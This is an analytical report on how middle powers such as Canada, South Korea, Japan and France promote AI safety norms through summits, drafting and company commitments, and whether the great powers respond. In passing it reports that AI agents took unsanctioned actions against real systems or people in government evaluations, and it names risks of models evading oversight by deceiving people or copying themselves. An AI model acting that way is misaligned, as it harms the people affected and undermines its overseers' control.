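# How middle powers promote AI safety norms, what they gain, and whether great powers respond

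## What are middle powers and norm entrepreneurs, and which states are both in AI?

A middle power is a state with considerable diplomatic and economic influence that cannot impose outcomes on others by itself. Canada and Australia are the standard examples, and South Korea, Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey have claimed the label more recently. A norm entrepreneur is an actor that tries to persuade others to accept a new standard of behaviour. Companies in the United States and China train almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Other governments face the risks of those models but have little authority over the firms that build them. Several have therefore acted as norm entrepreneurs by hosting summits, funding scientific reports and drafting principles, hoping that the US and Chinese governments and the companies will come to regard certain precautions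 as normal.

### Three definitions of a middle power

The idea that some states sit between the great and the small dates back at least to the sixteenth century, when the Italian thinker Giovanni Botero sorted states into three sizes. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, trace the modern term to Canadian officials in the negotiations that created the United Nations. Canada and Australia wanted a part in running the post-war world, and they argued that states able to contribute to peace and economic stability deserved more recognition than powerless states. Their bid for representation on the Security Council failed, but the term remained in use, and scholars have been trying to define it ever since.

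Some researchers identify middle powers by ranking states by economic output, military strength or population and calling some band of the ranking "middle", but they seem to be applying some other, unstated test. Robertson and Carr point out that Canada and Australia, two of the usual members, generally rank between eighth and fifteenth of 195 states, well above the middle. Russia and Iran had the eleventh and eighteenth largest economies in 2022 by their count, yet almost never appear in the middle power literature.

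In 1993 Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal made the behavioural test explicit. They defined a middle power as a state that looks for multilateral solutions, favours compromise and builds coalitions around particular problems. This definition is still the most popular, but critics call it circular because scholars pick out middle powers by their foreign policy, notice that these states resemble one another, and then use the resemblance to explain the foreign policy. *The concept of a middle power in international relations* (Jordaan 2003) credits this point to the political scientist David Black. Higgott (2026) has since conceded that middle powers were never as multilateralist or public-spirited as the model suggested, and that plenty of other states seek compromise too.

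A third group of scholars defines a middle power as a state that describes itself as one. Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Australia formed a group on this basis in 2013, called MIKTA after their initials. Andrew Carr, writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is Australia a middle power?*, recalls that the Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd used the label to seek a role in larger forums, succeeding at the G20 but failing at the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. Carr also notes that critics can fairly question the label's value if a state only has to claim it.

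Even the states that most scholars accept as middle powers differ widely, so Jordaan divides them into two groups. Traditional middle powers, such as Canada, Australia, Norway and Sweden, are rich, stable and fairly equal societies that became prominent in the role during the Cold War and have little influence in their own regions. Emerging middle powers, such as Brazil, South Africa, Malaysia and Turkey, took on the role after the Cold War. They are more unequal, their democracies are newer or less stable, and they have considerable influence in their regions. The emerging group pushes for reform of international rules, while the traditional group mostly offers concessions to those who want reform. Neither wants to overturn the system. Jordaan thinks both groups help stabilise and legitimise an order that benefits them, so their apparent selflessness is often a long-term interest in predictability.

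Robertson and Carr argue that scholars should stop using the term "middle power". They followed six self-described middle powers over two decades and found that the old assumptions (an international outlook, a preference for multilateral bodies, good citizenship) no longer set these states apart. Politicians, however, have embraced the term, most prominently the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney in a speech at Davos in January 2026. Higgott takes an intermediate position, finding the definition still elusive but arguing that states outside the great powers have more room for manoeuvre than they had in the Cold War, and that the southern ones among them now matter at least as much as the northern ones. They use that room to hedge, siding with Washington on some issues and Beijing on others. The label alone is therefore not evidence that a government is cooperative, neutral or concerned about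 safety.

### The narrower definition in AI

Writers on AI have mostly kept the term "middle power" but changed the criteria for it. Anton Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, applies it to most advanced economies other than the United States and China. The London think tank Chatham House uses it for states that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it.

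*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition. An AI middle power is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models and what they must demonstrate. The definition does not require an advanced economy, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the paper's sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

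The threshold for counting as a frontier developer comes from Senate Bill 53, a Californian law of 2025, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model at or above that threshold by 30 July 2026. This rule can be checked, but it measures the computation used in training and doesn't directly measure what the resulting model can do. A company with better methods could build a leading model below the threshold, and its home state would still count as a middle power.

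Four countries show where the definition holds and where it strains.

Canada is the easiest state to classify as a middle power. The Toronto company Cohere trains and releases general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place it below the threshold for estimated compute. Canada also meets every older definition of a middle power, and its officials coined the term.

France passes the AI test on the same grounds, because Mistral AI, in Paris, is a real developer that falls short of the threshold. The older definitions fit France badly because it has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council. When the analyst Cliff Kupchan counted France and Germany as middle powers, Higgott called the claim somewhat cavalier. France is better described as a traditional great power with a middling position in AI, so its governments can call on diplomatic resources that Canada or South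 Korea lack.

The United Kingdom is the hardest of the four to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, is based in London, so a rule about where a developer has its headquarters could disqualify Britain if read literally. Schwab and colleagues still include it among their twenty. This makes sense if the developer is Google, a Californian company whose management decides what to train and where. It is less consistent with their underlying rationale, which is whether a government can regulate at the point where a model acquires its capabilities. Parliament could in principle legislate for a laboratory in Britain, though Google could respond by moving the work.

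Britain also has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 the institute reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Few governments have this kind of information, but Schwab and colleagues find that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its own findings. The defence institute RUSI calls Britain and Canada "trusted middle powers" in *Collaborative AI Governance*. The phrase is defensible for Britain in AI, though DeepMind remains a reason for doubt.

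India reverses the French pattern. Jordaan left it out of the middle-power category in 2003 because it was a nuclear power outside the West, and "middle" is an odd word for a country with its size and ambitions. But it fits the category when states are classified by whether they train frontier models. Leicht names India alongside Germany, France, Japan and South Korea, and Schwab and colleagues also include it.

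A definition this broad groups states with very little in common. Schwab and colleagues scored their twenty jurisdictions on economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy and other measures, with results ranging from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. But all of them must deal with models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax, and some respond by promoting norms.

### Norms and the people who promote them

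*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" implies a judgement, so actors earn approval for following a norm and attract blame for breaking it. The political scientist James Fearon put the general form as "good people do X in situations A, B and C". In AI, a norm might be that responsible developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before they release it.

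Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from compliance with it, because otherwise nobody could ask whether norms change behaviour. Their evidence for a norm is what governments say. When a government feels obliged to explain why it is doing something, it acknowledges that others think it should not. Researchers can use such explanations to detect a norm early, but the explanations show only that the norm exists, not whether it has changed anyone's conduct.

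Norm entrepreneurs are the people who build these standards. They name a problem, describe it in a way that makes existing practice look wrong, and press others to agree. The norms they promote always have to compete with those already in place. Finnemore and Sikkink mainly meant individuals and campaign groups, such as Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker who helped to found the Red Cross after seeing the battlefield of Solferino in 1859. They called the first governments that entrepreneurs persuaded "norm leaders". Calling Canada or South Korea a norm entrepreneur therefore stretches the original usage, which matters when explaining their motives. Finnemore and Sikkink say that entrepreneurs act out of empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. A foreign ministry may do so too, but it also has to consider trade interests, voters and its budget.

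Three other roles are easy to confuse with this one.

A norm entrepreneur wants a particular standard to win, while a mediator helps rivals reach an agreement and may not much mind which one. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (January 2026) argues that because the great powers cannot credibly check one another's AI capabilities or promises, technically able states in between can certify, mediate and translate across rival systems of rules. The paper compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and finds that they gain influence by delaying and hedging, by aligning selectively, and by acting as go-betweens on norms. A government can try to be both a mediator and a norm entrepreneur, but it gives up some of its standing as a neutral party when it campaigns for a rule.

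A regulator makes law for its own territory and punishes those who break it. The European Union does this with its AI Act, which places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in its market, whether or not they agree with the rules. A norm entrepreneur has no penalty to threaten, so it depends on persuasion.

Other states simply sign. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI from the 2024 summit: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea convened the summit and worked to get the others to agree on a text. The list does not distinguish it from a government that only sent a minister. A better guide to which states are norm entrepreneurs is whether they voluntarily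 drafted language, spent money or lobbied reluctant governments.

### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the career of a successful norm into three stages, with different actors, motives and mechanisms in each.

In the first stage, emergence, entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of governments. They need what Finnemore and Sikkink call an organisational platform, either a campaign group created for the norm or a standing body such as the United Nations. The platform supplies information and access to officials and the press. Supporters must usually also get the norm built into international rules or organisations before it can spread widely, because a written rule defines what counts as a violation.

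In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens. The main mechanism is socialisation, in which states, international organisations and campaign networks praise governments that conform and criticise those that hold out, sometimes adding material rewards and penalties. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that governments give in because they want legitimacy abroad and among their own voters, because they want to belong, and because their leaders want to be well regarded and to think well of themselves.

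In the third stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Professions and bureaucracies train their members to follow it, and habit makes compliance almost automatic. For example, few people now debate whether an army may shoot medical staff. Most norms never reach this stage, and many fail in the first.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. A third of the United Nations' 193 current members is about 64 states. They present the one-third figure as a tentative generalisation from past cases and say that nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs or a way to predict it.

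Having many adopters is also not enough, because some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. Which states are critical depends on the issue, and a state can also matter because of its moral standing.

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines went through the whole sequence unusually quickly. Campaign groups had been pressing for a ban, using graphic images of what mines do to civilians. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, gave them a platform by inviting governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a treaty. By May 1997 about sixty states, close to a third of all states, supported a ban. France and Britain, whose support was critical because they produced mines, joined them in the middle of that year. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela carried moral weight, especially in Africa.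 In December the treaty drew 124 states. The United States had backed the idea at first but refused to join, and the cascade continued without it. American officials still explained why they needed mines in Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink read as a sign that they recognised the norm.

Advocates of AI norms like this precedent because a middle power led and a superpower's refusal did not stop it, but AI differs from mines in two ways. First, the harm from a mine is visible and its cause is obvious. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research by Sikkink and Margaret Keck which found that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the causal chain is short. The gravest risks that people attribute to frontier AI are mostly prospective, and experts dispute the causal chain behind them. Second, different states are critical. A mine ban helps people wherever governments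 observe it, even if the United States stays out, but a standard for training frontier models does little if the countries where companies train them stay out, because the models reach everyone else anyway. By the test that made France and Britain critical in 1997, the critical states in AI are the United States and China, and sixty-four signatures from other countries would not make up for their absence.

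AI also complicates the theory because many AI norms concern the conduct of companies, while Finnemore and Sikkink write about standards for states. They touch on companies only in a footnote, where they mention environmental activists who lobbied McDonald's directly over its packaging and treat such cases as exceptions. Approaching companies directly is more common in AI, and a middle power may win promises from a frontier developer whose home government has made none.

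### The states that are both, and the summits they hosted

Canada and South Korea most clearly fit both descriptions in AI. Neither hosts a frontier developer, and each has put money or diplomatic effort into a standard for others to adopt. France also fits if the AI test is the deciding one. Britain began the summit series but is a borderline case because DeepMind is based there. Switzerland and Singapore host no frontier developer either, but much of what they offer is closer to mediation than to promoting norms. India hosted a summit and, like any host, had a say in the agenda, but hosting alone does not make a state a norm entrepreneur.

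The summits have been the main platform for this activity. Each host so far has produced a soft-law text, meaning written commitments that no court or regulator can enforce.

| Summit | Date | Host | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration |
| Paris | February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
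| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva | 2027 | Switzerland | None yet |

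## How can a state that builds no frontier AI change what others do?

The summit texts listed above are not binding, so a host has to give other governments and companies a reason to follow them. Its chances of success depend on which reasons each government or company responds to.

### Persuasion, standing and fear of a cost

A target may comply because its officials or engineers look at the evidence and conclude that the precaution is sensible. It may instead comply without being persuaded, because it wants other governments, customers or voters to think well of it. Or it may fear a cost, such as a fine, a lost contract or exclusion from a market.

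Persuasion, concern for standing and fear of penalties usually act together, but they lead companies to behave differently. A persuaded company keeps up a practice when nobody is watching and extends it to cases the text never mentioned. A company concerned with its standing does the visible parts and stops when others no longer pay attention. A company that fears a penalty complies for as long as the penalty remains in place. Middle powers can seldom threaten serious penalties unless they have a large market or control part of the chip supply chain, so most of them rely on persuasion and standing.

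Appeals to a state's standing work only if it wants the approval of those judging it. The motives for conforming that Finnemore and Sikkink identify (legitimacy, belonging and esteem) all depend on wanting that approval. A government that won office by promising to ignore foreign opinion seeks approval at home instead, and criticism from abroad can increase its support there. If it gains more at home than it loses abroad, more criticism makes refusing the norm more attractive.

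A powerful government can also seek support from friendlier countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. A month later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Both governments can therefore lose a middle power's approval without becoming isolated. Companies are easier to influence through disapproval because they sell to foreign customers and recruit staff who read the news.

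### Six routes of influence

A state's most obvious way to influence others is to host a meeting, because the host chooses the date, the guests and the agenda. Invited governments then have to prepare positions on subjects they might have ignored, and the deadline pushes them to agree on a text. According to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, companies and campaigners now attend many of these meetings, but states still control the agenda and how soft-law commitments are negotiated and carried out.

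Hosting a summit is a poor way to influence a state whose attendance the host badly needs, if that state has less need of the meeting. In 2026 France chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) describes what President Macron did to secure Donald Trump's attendance at the leaders' summit in Évian that June. He moved the date to avoid Trump's birthday celebrations and invited Kenya instead of South Africa, after Trump threatened a boycott if South Africa attended. He also left out subjects that the United States would not engage on, including broad governance of digital technology. Trump stayed to the end, but France had given up much of its power over the agenda to get him there. Chatham House suggests that France could also have published separate declarations with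 the other members and guest countries, without asking the United States to sign.

Framing means naming the problem. If others adopt the name, it determines which ministries send people and which remedies seem relevant. Governments that see advanced AI as a safety problem will discuss testing, while those that see it as a growth problem will discuss adoption by small businesses. A frame needs to fit something the audience already worries about and survive competition from other frames. Natorski finds that international texts on AI routinely pair opportunities with risks. The pairing makes agreement easier, but it also lets the next host shift the emphasis from one to the other without repudiating anything. When Canada hosted the G7 in 2025, the leaders' statement on AI focused on growth, prosperity and competitiveness. Shamir and Khullar (2025) observed in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity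 for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of leading models was mostly absent from the leaders' discussions.

Drafting gives a state influence because negotiators usually edit the text in front of them rather than start again. Each objection takes time and uses up goodwill, so many of the drafter's choices survive, and officials later copy the agreed wording into other documents. The drafter needs a recognised role, such as chairing a meeting, and a body to look after the text once that role ends. Omissions can survive too. *The Gender Code* (2025) notes that neither of the two main texts of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process explicitly mentions gender. Anyone who builds a questionnaire from those texts starts with the same gap.

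A state can also supply trusted knowledge by paying experts to assess the evidence. Governments that distrust one another accept the findings as a common starting point, so they can argue about what to do rather than whether the risk exists. The experts must be independent of their sponsor, which limits what the sponsor can get from them. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who chair the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, declined to recommend policies in its first report because they thought that would politicise the evidence. Experts also need access to information from inside the leading laboratories. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which participants complained that outsiders see little of how these laboratories manage risks internally, beyond what the companies publish.

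A coalition puts pressure on the states outside it by making their absence conspicuous. A few states sign first, others join because their neighbours have, and eventually a state whose participation is critical finds it awkward or against its interests to stay out. This works only if the members matter to that state and membership commits them to something. A coalition that requires nothing of its members can grow quickly without putting pressure on anyone.

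A state that builds no frontier AI can also deal directly with companies. It can ask a developer for a public promise or disclosure, which customers, employees and journalists can then compare with the company's conduct. South Korea and Britain obtained such promises from 16 developers in Seoul in 2024. This approach doesn't require the consent of the company's home government, but the promises must be specific enough to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) shows how to check promises that companies made to the US government. For example, the test for a pledge to report safety evaluations is whether the company publicly reports the evaluations it conducted.

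Companies have become prominent enough for this route to resemble diplomacy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the G7 leaders at Évian. But five days earlier, on 12 June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. The company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). A developer's own government can therefore prevent it from keeping its promises to foreign governments.

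An observer would look for different evidence on each route:

| Route | Sign that it worked | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | A reluctant government sends people who can decide, and the subject stays on the agenda | The government comes only after the host drops the subject, or sends junior staff |
| Framing | Opponents use the host's terms in their own laws and speeches | The next host replaces the terms |
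| Drafting | Later texts reuse the provisions and somebody monitors them | Governments praise the text and nobody uses it |
| Trusted knowledge | Rival governments cite the same findings | Each government cites its own experts |
| Coalition | A critical state joins, or feels obliged to explain why it hasn't | Membership grows only among states with no hold over the problem |
| Companies | A company adopts a new practice after the promise, and outsiders can check it | The company publishes an account of what it already did |

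A host that asks companies to do what they were about to do anyway will look influential. To judge its actual influence, an observer needs to know what the companies were doing beforehand and what else was pushing them in the same direction.

### Brokers between Washington and Beijing

All six routes assume that a middle power wants a particular outcome and tries to persuade others to support it. Ha-Chi Tran, of the London School of Economics, argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that some states gain influence just from their position between the rival great powers. These states have real technical capacity and ties to both powers. Tran calls them technological swing states, after the American states that neither party can count on.

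The argument starts from how hard modern AI models are to understand. Developers cannot trace most outputs to a recognisable cause, and tools for explaining the same output can contradict each other. Companies keep their designs secret for commercial reasons, and governments increasingly treat disclosure as a security risk. Regulators have therefore turned to procedures such as audits, certificates and test records, much as medicines regulators approve drugs on trial evidence without fully understanding how the drugs work. Authority then passes to whoever runs procedures that others trust. Tran thinks this gives a state with links to both Washington and Beijing a chance to certify and mediate.

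South Korea is the paper's example of delay and hedging. It sent more than half its semiconductor exports to China in 2024 while remaining a US ally, and neither power wants to drive it towards the other. After the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American machines. Singapore aligns selectively, choosing partners issue by issue. It has tried to make its AI governance framework, first issued in 2019, compatible with several sets of international rules. India tries to influence how the problem is defined, and used the G20 summit it hosted in 2023 to move the discussion towards development and inclusion.

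The premise about opacity conflates the difficulty of explaining a model's answers with the difficulty of getting access to test it. Even though it is hard to explain why a model produced a given answer, a tester with access can measure whether it can, say, break into a computer network. Washington and Beijing lack access to each other's unreleased models and data centres. A third country lacks it too, so the reliability of its certificate would be limited by the access a developer had granted.

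The theory also works only if the great powers want a broker, and none of the three cases includes an example of either one accepting another country's certification of its rival's AI. South Korea won commercial concessions on chip equipment, which have little to do with safety. They also depended on American discretion, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. Tran counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule from early 2025, as a further protection. Shamir and Khullar note that Washington had repealed that rule by June 2025.

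India may have voiced a preference that most governments already had. When the United Nations consulted on its first global dialogue on AI in 2026, governments ranked building up countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Tran, however, argues that India changed what other governments wanted.

Finally, a broker needs to be able to work with both sides. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report worried that China's new organisation and Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group with 24 signatories, would push countries to think in terms of two camps. Rivalry makes a broker more useful but also makes the role riskier. The split is far from complete, however, and the same participants described firms that mix American and Chinese models.

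Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start and that the paper doesn't offer a full causal theory. The theory also allows for unintended influence, which makes it hard to refute, because a government whose ministries cannot agree looks much like one that is deliberately hedging. A convincing success would be a testing method or an incident-reporting form that a third state wrote and both great powers used. Until there is one, the theory is better at explaining how middle powers protect their own options than how they could make AI safer.

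### The Hiroshima Process

Japan's experience is a fuller test of the drafting route. Japan hosts no frontier developer, but it chaired the G7 in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made generative AI a pressing subject for governments. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May summit. It produced an analysis of priority risks and opportunities, guiding principles for everyone involved in AI, a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced systems, and a programme of joint projects. The code's 11 actions are addressed directly to developers, so an American company could follow them whatever the US government did.

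Japan then tried to widen the group. In May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched a Friends Group of countries that support the process, and Nordot (2024) reported that he pledged to take the lead in forming global rules on generative AI. More than 49 countries and regions had joined by the launch, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. The group met again in Tokyo in March 2026 and announced an action plan that members carry out voluntarily.

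Italy, which took over the G7 presidency in 2024, had the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, design a system to monitor whether organisations were following the code. Many declarations have no such system. The OECD piloted a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and opened it for general use in February 2025. The questions follow the code's 11 actions, including risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

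In April 2025 the OECD published the first round of reports, which came from 20 organisations, although its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives the number as 25. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and much smaller research, advisory and educational bodies. Drafting and dealing directly with companies had therefore reached several of the most important developers, even though no American law required them to take part.

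OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises how organisations say they identify and manage risks. They often combine measurements with expert judgement and have testers attack their systems. Those building highly capable models reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Many described layered security, including penetration tests and real-time monitoring. Most tell users when they are dealing with AI, but technical marks such as watermarks were largely still in trials at the bigger firms. Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclose much of the same information only in contracts.

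The reports describe companies' practices but do not prove that companies follow them. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish companies for being honest. That is a fair concern in a voluntary scheme, but without comparison a company faces very little consequence for a weak report. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, recommend stronger verification and more clarity about who the reports are for.

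The companies' own explanations suggest why they took part. The OECD found that some used their report to signal diplomatically that they accept international norms, which is a matter of standing. Others were preparing for regulation or reassuring clients, which is closer to avoiding a cost. Hersey (2025) notes in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the reports emphasise EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern their AI, so the EU may deserve some of the credit. There is less evidence of persuasion. The closest is that several organisations said the exercise had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff.

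The OECD launched a second version of its reporting form for AI companies on 28 May 2026. The original relied on open questions, which made the answers hard to compare. The new form uses structured questions and separates companies that develop models from those that build applications on them or use them. It also asks explicitly about AI agents and about systemic risks, for which it gives indicative thresholds, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026). The paper notes that in this kind of reporting, a company could describe its risk management process without naming any risk it faces or saying how it reduces that risk. It recommends requiring companies to link each safeguard to a specific risk.

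The revision also changed the intended audience and was designed above all to bring in small and medium-sized businesses. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by the launch. The OECD's (2026) list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere, as well as a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, xAI or the leading Chinese developers. These are only pledges, and Anthropic's absence doesn't mean that it has withdrawn, since it filed in the first round. But the code was written for developers of advanced AI, so the number of participants is a poor measure of its success. The absence of Chinese developers is more informative, because the process came from a club that China does not belong to.

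Less than three weeks after the launch, the G7 leaders met at Évian and issued nine texts, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima Process. Tanner and colleagues noted the omission, and *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) does not include the process in its list of institutions named in the texts. Neither source gives a reason, and no government appears to have offered one publicly.

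The leaders more likely left the process out because their agenda had no place for it than because the United States vetoed the process itself. France had avoided broad digital governance to keep Trump engaged, and the leaders were concerned with the immediate effects of new models. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI, and cyber experts to share more information. They may also have considered a reporting form a matter that ministers had already settled. An American veto is possible but doesn't fit the record well, because on 29 May the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), with the United States taking part, had commended the revised framework and called for wider participation.

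G7 hosts also like to promote their own projects. At the closing press conference, Macron traced the G7's work on AI to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which France and Canada had backed, and proposed a new platform for democracies to set common standards for frontier models. He did not mention Hiroshima (Macron 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). Japan's Hiroshima text had lasted through three later presidencies because Italy gave it a monitoring system and the OECD had staff to run it. The United States takes the G7 chair in 2027.

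## What did South Korea's 2024 summit produce, and did companies keep their promises?

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. China Daily reported that leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session, and their technology ministers, Lee Jong Ho and Michelle Donelan, co-chaired the ministers' session.

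Britain's main contribution was its existing relationship with the developers, four of which had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. That relationship was already strained. Politico had reported in April that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

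South Korea brought in two large Korean companies, Naver and Samsung, and the agenda widened. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* called the agreement on innovation and inclusiveness the meeting's biggest achievement, since Bletchley had focused on safety. Yoon also announced plans for a Korean safety institute, as The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported. The wider agenda gave governments that wanted their own AI industries a reason to take part.

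### Three texts from governments

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces with its companion texts. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", supported the Hiroshima code of conduct and encouraged cooperation among safety institutes. The declaration sets no threshold, deadline or duty. The leaders only "note" the companies' promises, a term diplomats use to mention something without endorsing it.

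The same leaders adopted an annex on cooperation in safety science. They suggested that governments might exchange evaluations, data sets and information about models "as appropriate", and said they aimed to form what became the international network of safety institutes.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the third and most specific text. They named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. This gave governments much the same task and the same deadline as the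 companies. They did not finish it, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

The United States signed all three texts and China signed none. China had signed at Bletchley, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that it signed again in Paris, so its refusal in Seoul was not a rejection of the summit series. But one of the two critical states did not sign the only government text that described dangerous capabilities in any detail.

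### What the companies promised

The hosts announced on the first day that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text. The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

The text also set out what a framework should contain. A company would assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It would describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds and the steps it would take if a model reached one. If no safeguard was good enough, the company would "not develop or deploy a model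 or system at all". A closing note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", a condition that matters a good deal to outsiders.

To make themselves accountable, companies also promised to assign responsibilities and resources for meeting these commitments, report publicly on how they were carrying them out, and explain what part outsiders played in checking that work. They also affirmed eight existing practices, including red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) and protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work).

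The companies kept much freedom. They set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or do disproportionate commercial harm, and they could change their approach if they published their reasons. The commitments covered only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The text didn't assign anyone to check compliance, so private groups did it.

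Nine of the 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Only Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was Chinese. The remaining six were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that the organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit and that the poor response did not necessarily show a lack of interest. On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the British government added four companies to the list of signatories: MiniMax and 01.AI from China, and Nvidia and Magic from the United States. That made 20 signatories, 11 of them American and three Chinese. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, drew attention to the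 increase in Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, have not signed.

Chinese industry also drew up its own safety commitments, and the Carnegie Endowment found their language similar to Seoul's. Both sets include promises to test for severe threats, be open about what models can and cannot do, and organise the company to keep its systems secure. The similarity is weak evidence that the Seoul framing reached companies that never signed, because Chinese companies could have taken the same ideas directly from their American competitors.

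### Twelve out of twenty

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, although xAI's was still a draft. The count comes from METR (2025), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models and first proposed such frameworks in 2023. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found that ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The group's list of failures includes Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, as well as Mistral, which had not. It gave its highest grade, a B-minus, to Anthropic.

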